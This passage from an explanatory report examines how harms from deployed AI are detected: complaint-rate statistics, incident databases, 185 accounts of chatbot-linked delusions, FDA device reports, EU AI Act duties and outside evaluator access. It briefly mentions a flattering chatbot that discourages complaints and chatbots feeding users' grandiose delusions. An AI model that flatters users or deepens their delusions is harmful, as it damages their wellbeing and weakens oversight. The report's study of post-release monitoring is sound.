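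| Who reports most | Reports needed, flagging above 1.2 times a group's share | True risk | Reports needed, flagging above 1.8 times | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

When people with poor finances reported most, many reports did not reflect the harm in question. The alarm then came sooner but tended to identify a less severely harmed group. Raising the margin from 1.2 to 1.8 made the alarm far slower. The researchers recommend starting with a small margin and increasing it.

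These results are better than the theory guarantees. In the last row, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so even a group with 1.8 times its share of reports was guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 0.67. The groups flagged first were worse off on average, but the researchers could check this only because the mortgage data include every applicant, information that a regulator with only reports would lack.

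The test compares groups who use the same system, but a company could adapt it to compare versions. If 20% of users have version B and they send 40% of the reports, B deserves investigation. If the company assigned versions at random, B's users would start out just as inclined to complain as everyone else. B could still change how willing they are to complain, since a flattering chatbot may leave people less willing to report it. The calculation also requires the share of users who have B, which outsiders seldom know.

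### Incident databases and the news

Public databases of AI incidents don't give the number of users either. The AI Incident Database and a similar one run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, mainly collect news stories about any AI system. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database generated 565 media reports, and that the average delay in reporting was 170 days. They conclude that statistical models of such data can't determine risk without expert judgment.

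The databases can also create news. In early 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study".

Mengesha and colleagues, whose estimates for chatbots and self-harm appear in "What it means to compare AI deployments instead of predicting harm", also searched both databases. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of harms described in those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries described general patterns instead of single events. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Matches in the OECD's database rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general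 articles, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

Incidents therefore rose while the estimated harm per use fell, but that estimate depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that about 60% of ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. If OpenAI's competitors did not improve in the same way, or if OpenAI graded too generously, harm per use would have fallen less, or not at all.

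### 185 reports about chatbots

A more detailed set of reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the users themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts (55%) described delusions, most often grandiose ones. Four described suicides. Common outcomes included isolation, the end of a relationship and the loss of a job.

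ChatGPT featured in 126 of the accounts, or 68%. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may reflect its market share. In the traffic data that Mengesha and colleagues used, OpenAI received roughly 60% to 75% of visits to the main chatbot services in 2024 and 2025. If every chatbot were equally dangerous per visit, we would expect about as many ChatGPT reports as the support group received.

Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, featured in only 15 accounts, but it also has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues give it 45 million monthly users for 2025, which works out to 0.33 accounts per million. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million in December, which gives 0.42 or 0.15 accounts per million. Character.AI therefore looks slightly safer than ChatGPT using the January figure, but more than twice as dangerous using the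 December one. The comparison also mixes weekly users with monthly ones and ignores how long people spend on each service.

The form may also have influenced what people reported. The version for relatives and friends lists ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI, and groups other chatbots under "Other". It asks whether the person thought the AI was conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the accounts of delusions. It also lists harms to tick, including psychosis, divorce and loss of a home. An open question about how the person changed gives some room to report other harms, but someone whose chatbot had given them bad tax advice would be unlikely to go to this website.

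Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. The GPT-4o update came out in April, the same month ChatGPT began to draw on users' past conversations. The timing doesn't establish that either change caused the harm, because chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened in August 2025, when recent events were presumably freshest in people's minds. Morrin and colleagues treat the whole collection as an early signal that can't establish cause or how common the problem is.

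### Reports about AI medical devices

Medical devices are a test of whether legal reporting duties solve these problems. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on AI devices. Its dataset covered 823 of the about 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, and included 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

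Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. (Babic and colleagues also say that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories add up to only 82%.) These counts don't show that the two products are unsafe, because MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, and Babic and colleagues point out that these manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. A system for monitoring heart rates had only two reports, but in both, the reporter said that it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended people.

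The reports were often incomplete or misleading. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not say whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and the reporter did not blame the device in either case.

The most serious objection is that some faults would go unreported even if everybody filled in the form perfectly. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient or doctor can tell, because an 80% chance allows for some healthy patients. The fault appears only when someone compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group, so nobody will report it as a malfunction. Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting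 system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, and suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on changes in how their devices perform and who uses them.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests how much the reports miss. It followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The researchers found no entry for 22 of the recalled devices in MAUDE or in a collection of safety notices from 18 European countries. Reports were still informative where they existed, since 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources had been recalled, compared with 2.7% of the devices that appeared in neither.

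### What the law requires after release

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American device rules in one respect, because it requires companies to monitor their systems as well as report incidents. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. A code of practice sets out similar monitoring for the most powerful general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues note that neither text sets a method for analysing the data, so a company could comply without comparing two versions of a system.

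The Act also requires reports of serious incidents, under Article 73 for high-risk systems and Article 55 for the most powerful general-purpose models. These reports go to different authorities, and nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. A serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights, so a new version that left a million people slightly lonelier would probably not count as one.

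When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed these rules in May 2026, the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. California's law covers only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's law, due to take effect in 2027, is similar. Neither law requires the reports to be published. They found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specifically for AI. The FDA's device rules don't fill the gap for chatbots, because the agency had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder, and people were using general-purpose ones instead.

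It is hard to tell from public records whether companies monitor their systems well. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Users, journalists, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest. But a database built from public reports will rarely include a problem that a company found and fixed quietly. The paper also found no evidence in 77% of incidents of the monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. That figure is weaker evidence of poor monitoring than it seems, because it comes from a keyword search of incident reports, and the incidents go back to 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act.

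### Who could compare companies

Comparing harms across companies requires several kinds of data that no single organisation usually has:

| Data | Who usually has it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Which version each user was randomly assigned | The company | Attributing a difference to a version |
| Number of users by version, age and country | The company | Turning reports into rates |
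| Users' sleep, debts, friendships and illnesses | Users, banks, hospitals | Finding harm that conversations don't show |

Even a model's developer may not have the first two. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that many people use models through other companies' apps. Duolingo, for example, has built a language-learning product on GPT-4, so it receives its learners' usage data. When people download an open model and run it on their own computers, there may be no central record of use.

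Stein and colleagues think governments are best placed to collect the data. They suggest asking companies for the number of users, the amount of use by region and industry, and what people use the systems for. A 2017 law that already lets Britain's statistics office compel businesses to answer surveys could serve as a model. Companies may object that such figures would help their competitors, and users expect their conversations to stay private. Totals by version and age group would avoid most of the privacy problem and be enough to calculate the rates that the Character.AI comparison lacked.

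Those rates would still not show which company's chatbot does more harm, because people choose their own chatbots. To rule out confounding, a regulator would need a trial that randomly assigned volunteers to different companies' chatbots.

Outside assessors who work within AI companies might get closer to the data. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the evaluation group that ran the trial with programmers, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to terms quoted in Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), METR's six researchers have laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Under the same terms, Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some kinds of information, including customer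 data.

Access like this could include usage counts and records of which users got which version, if Anthropic's risk teams can see them, but it doesn't guarantee either. The arrangement is meant for assessing Anthropic's safety practices and the risks of its models, so METR may have no reason to ask how users are sleeping. A month earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should be able to see.

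OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit four outside assessors, including METR, each within an agreed scope. Its earlier arrangements were narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a check on a model's critical safety capabilities and safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided two forms of the model, its unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. The list includes no usage counts, assignment records or user outcomes. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve what METR published.

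METR now works with both companies, so it could in principle ask each for the same figures. It would be most useful to request the results of past A/B tests, broken down by version and by every recorded outcome, because random assignment already controls for confounding. METR could then check whether similar changes, such as adding memory, had similar effects at both companies, though only on outcomes the companies had recorded.
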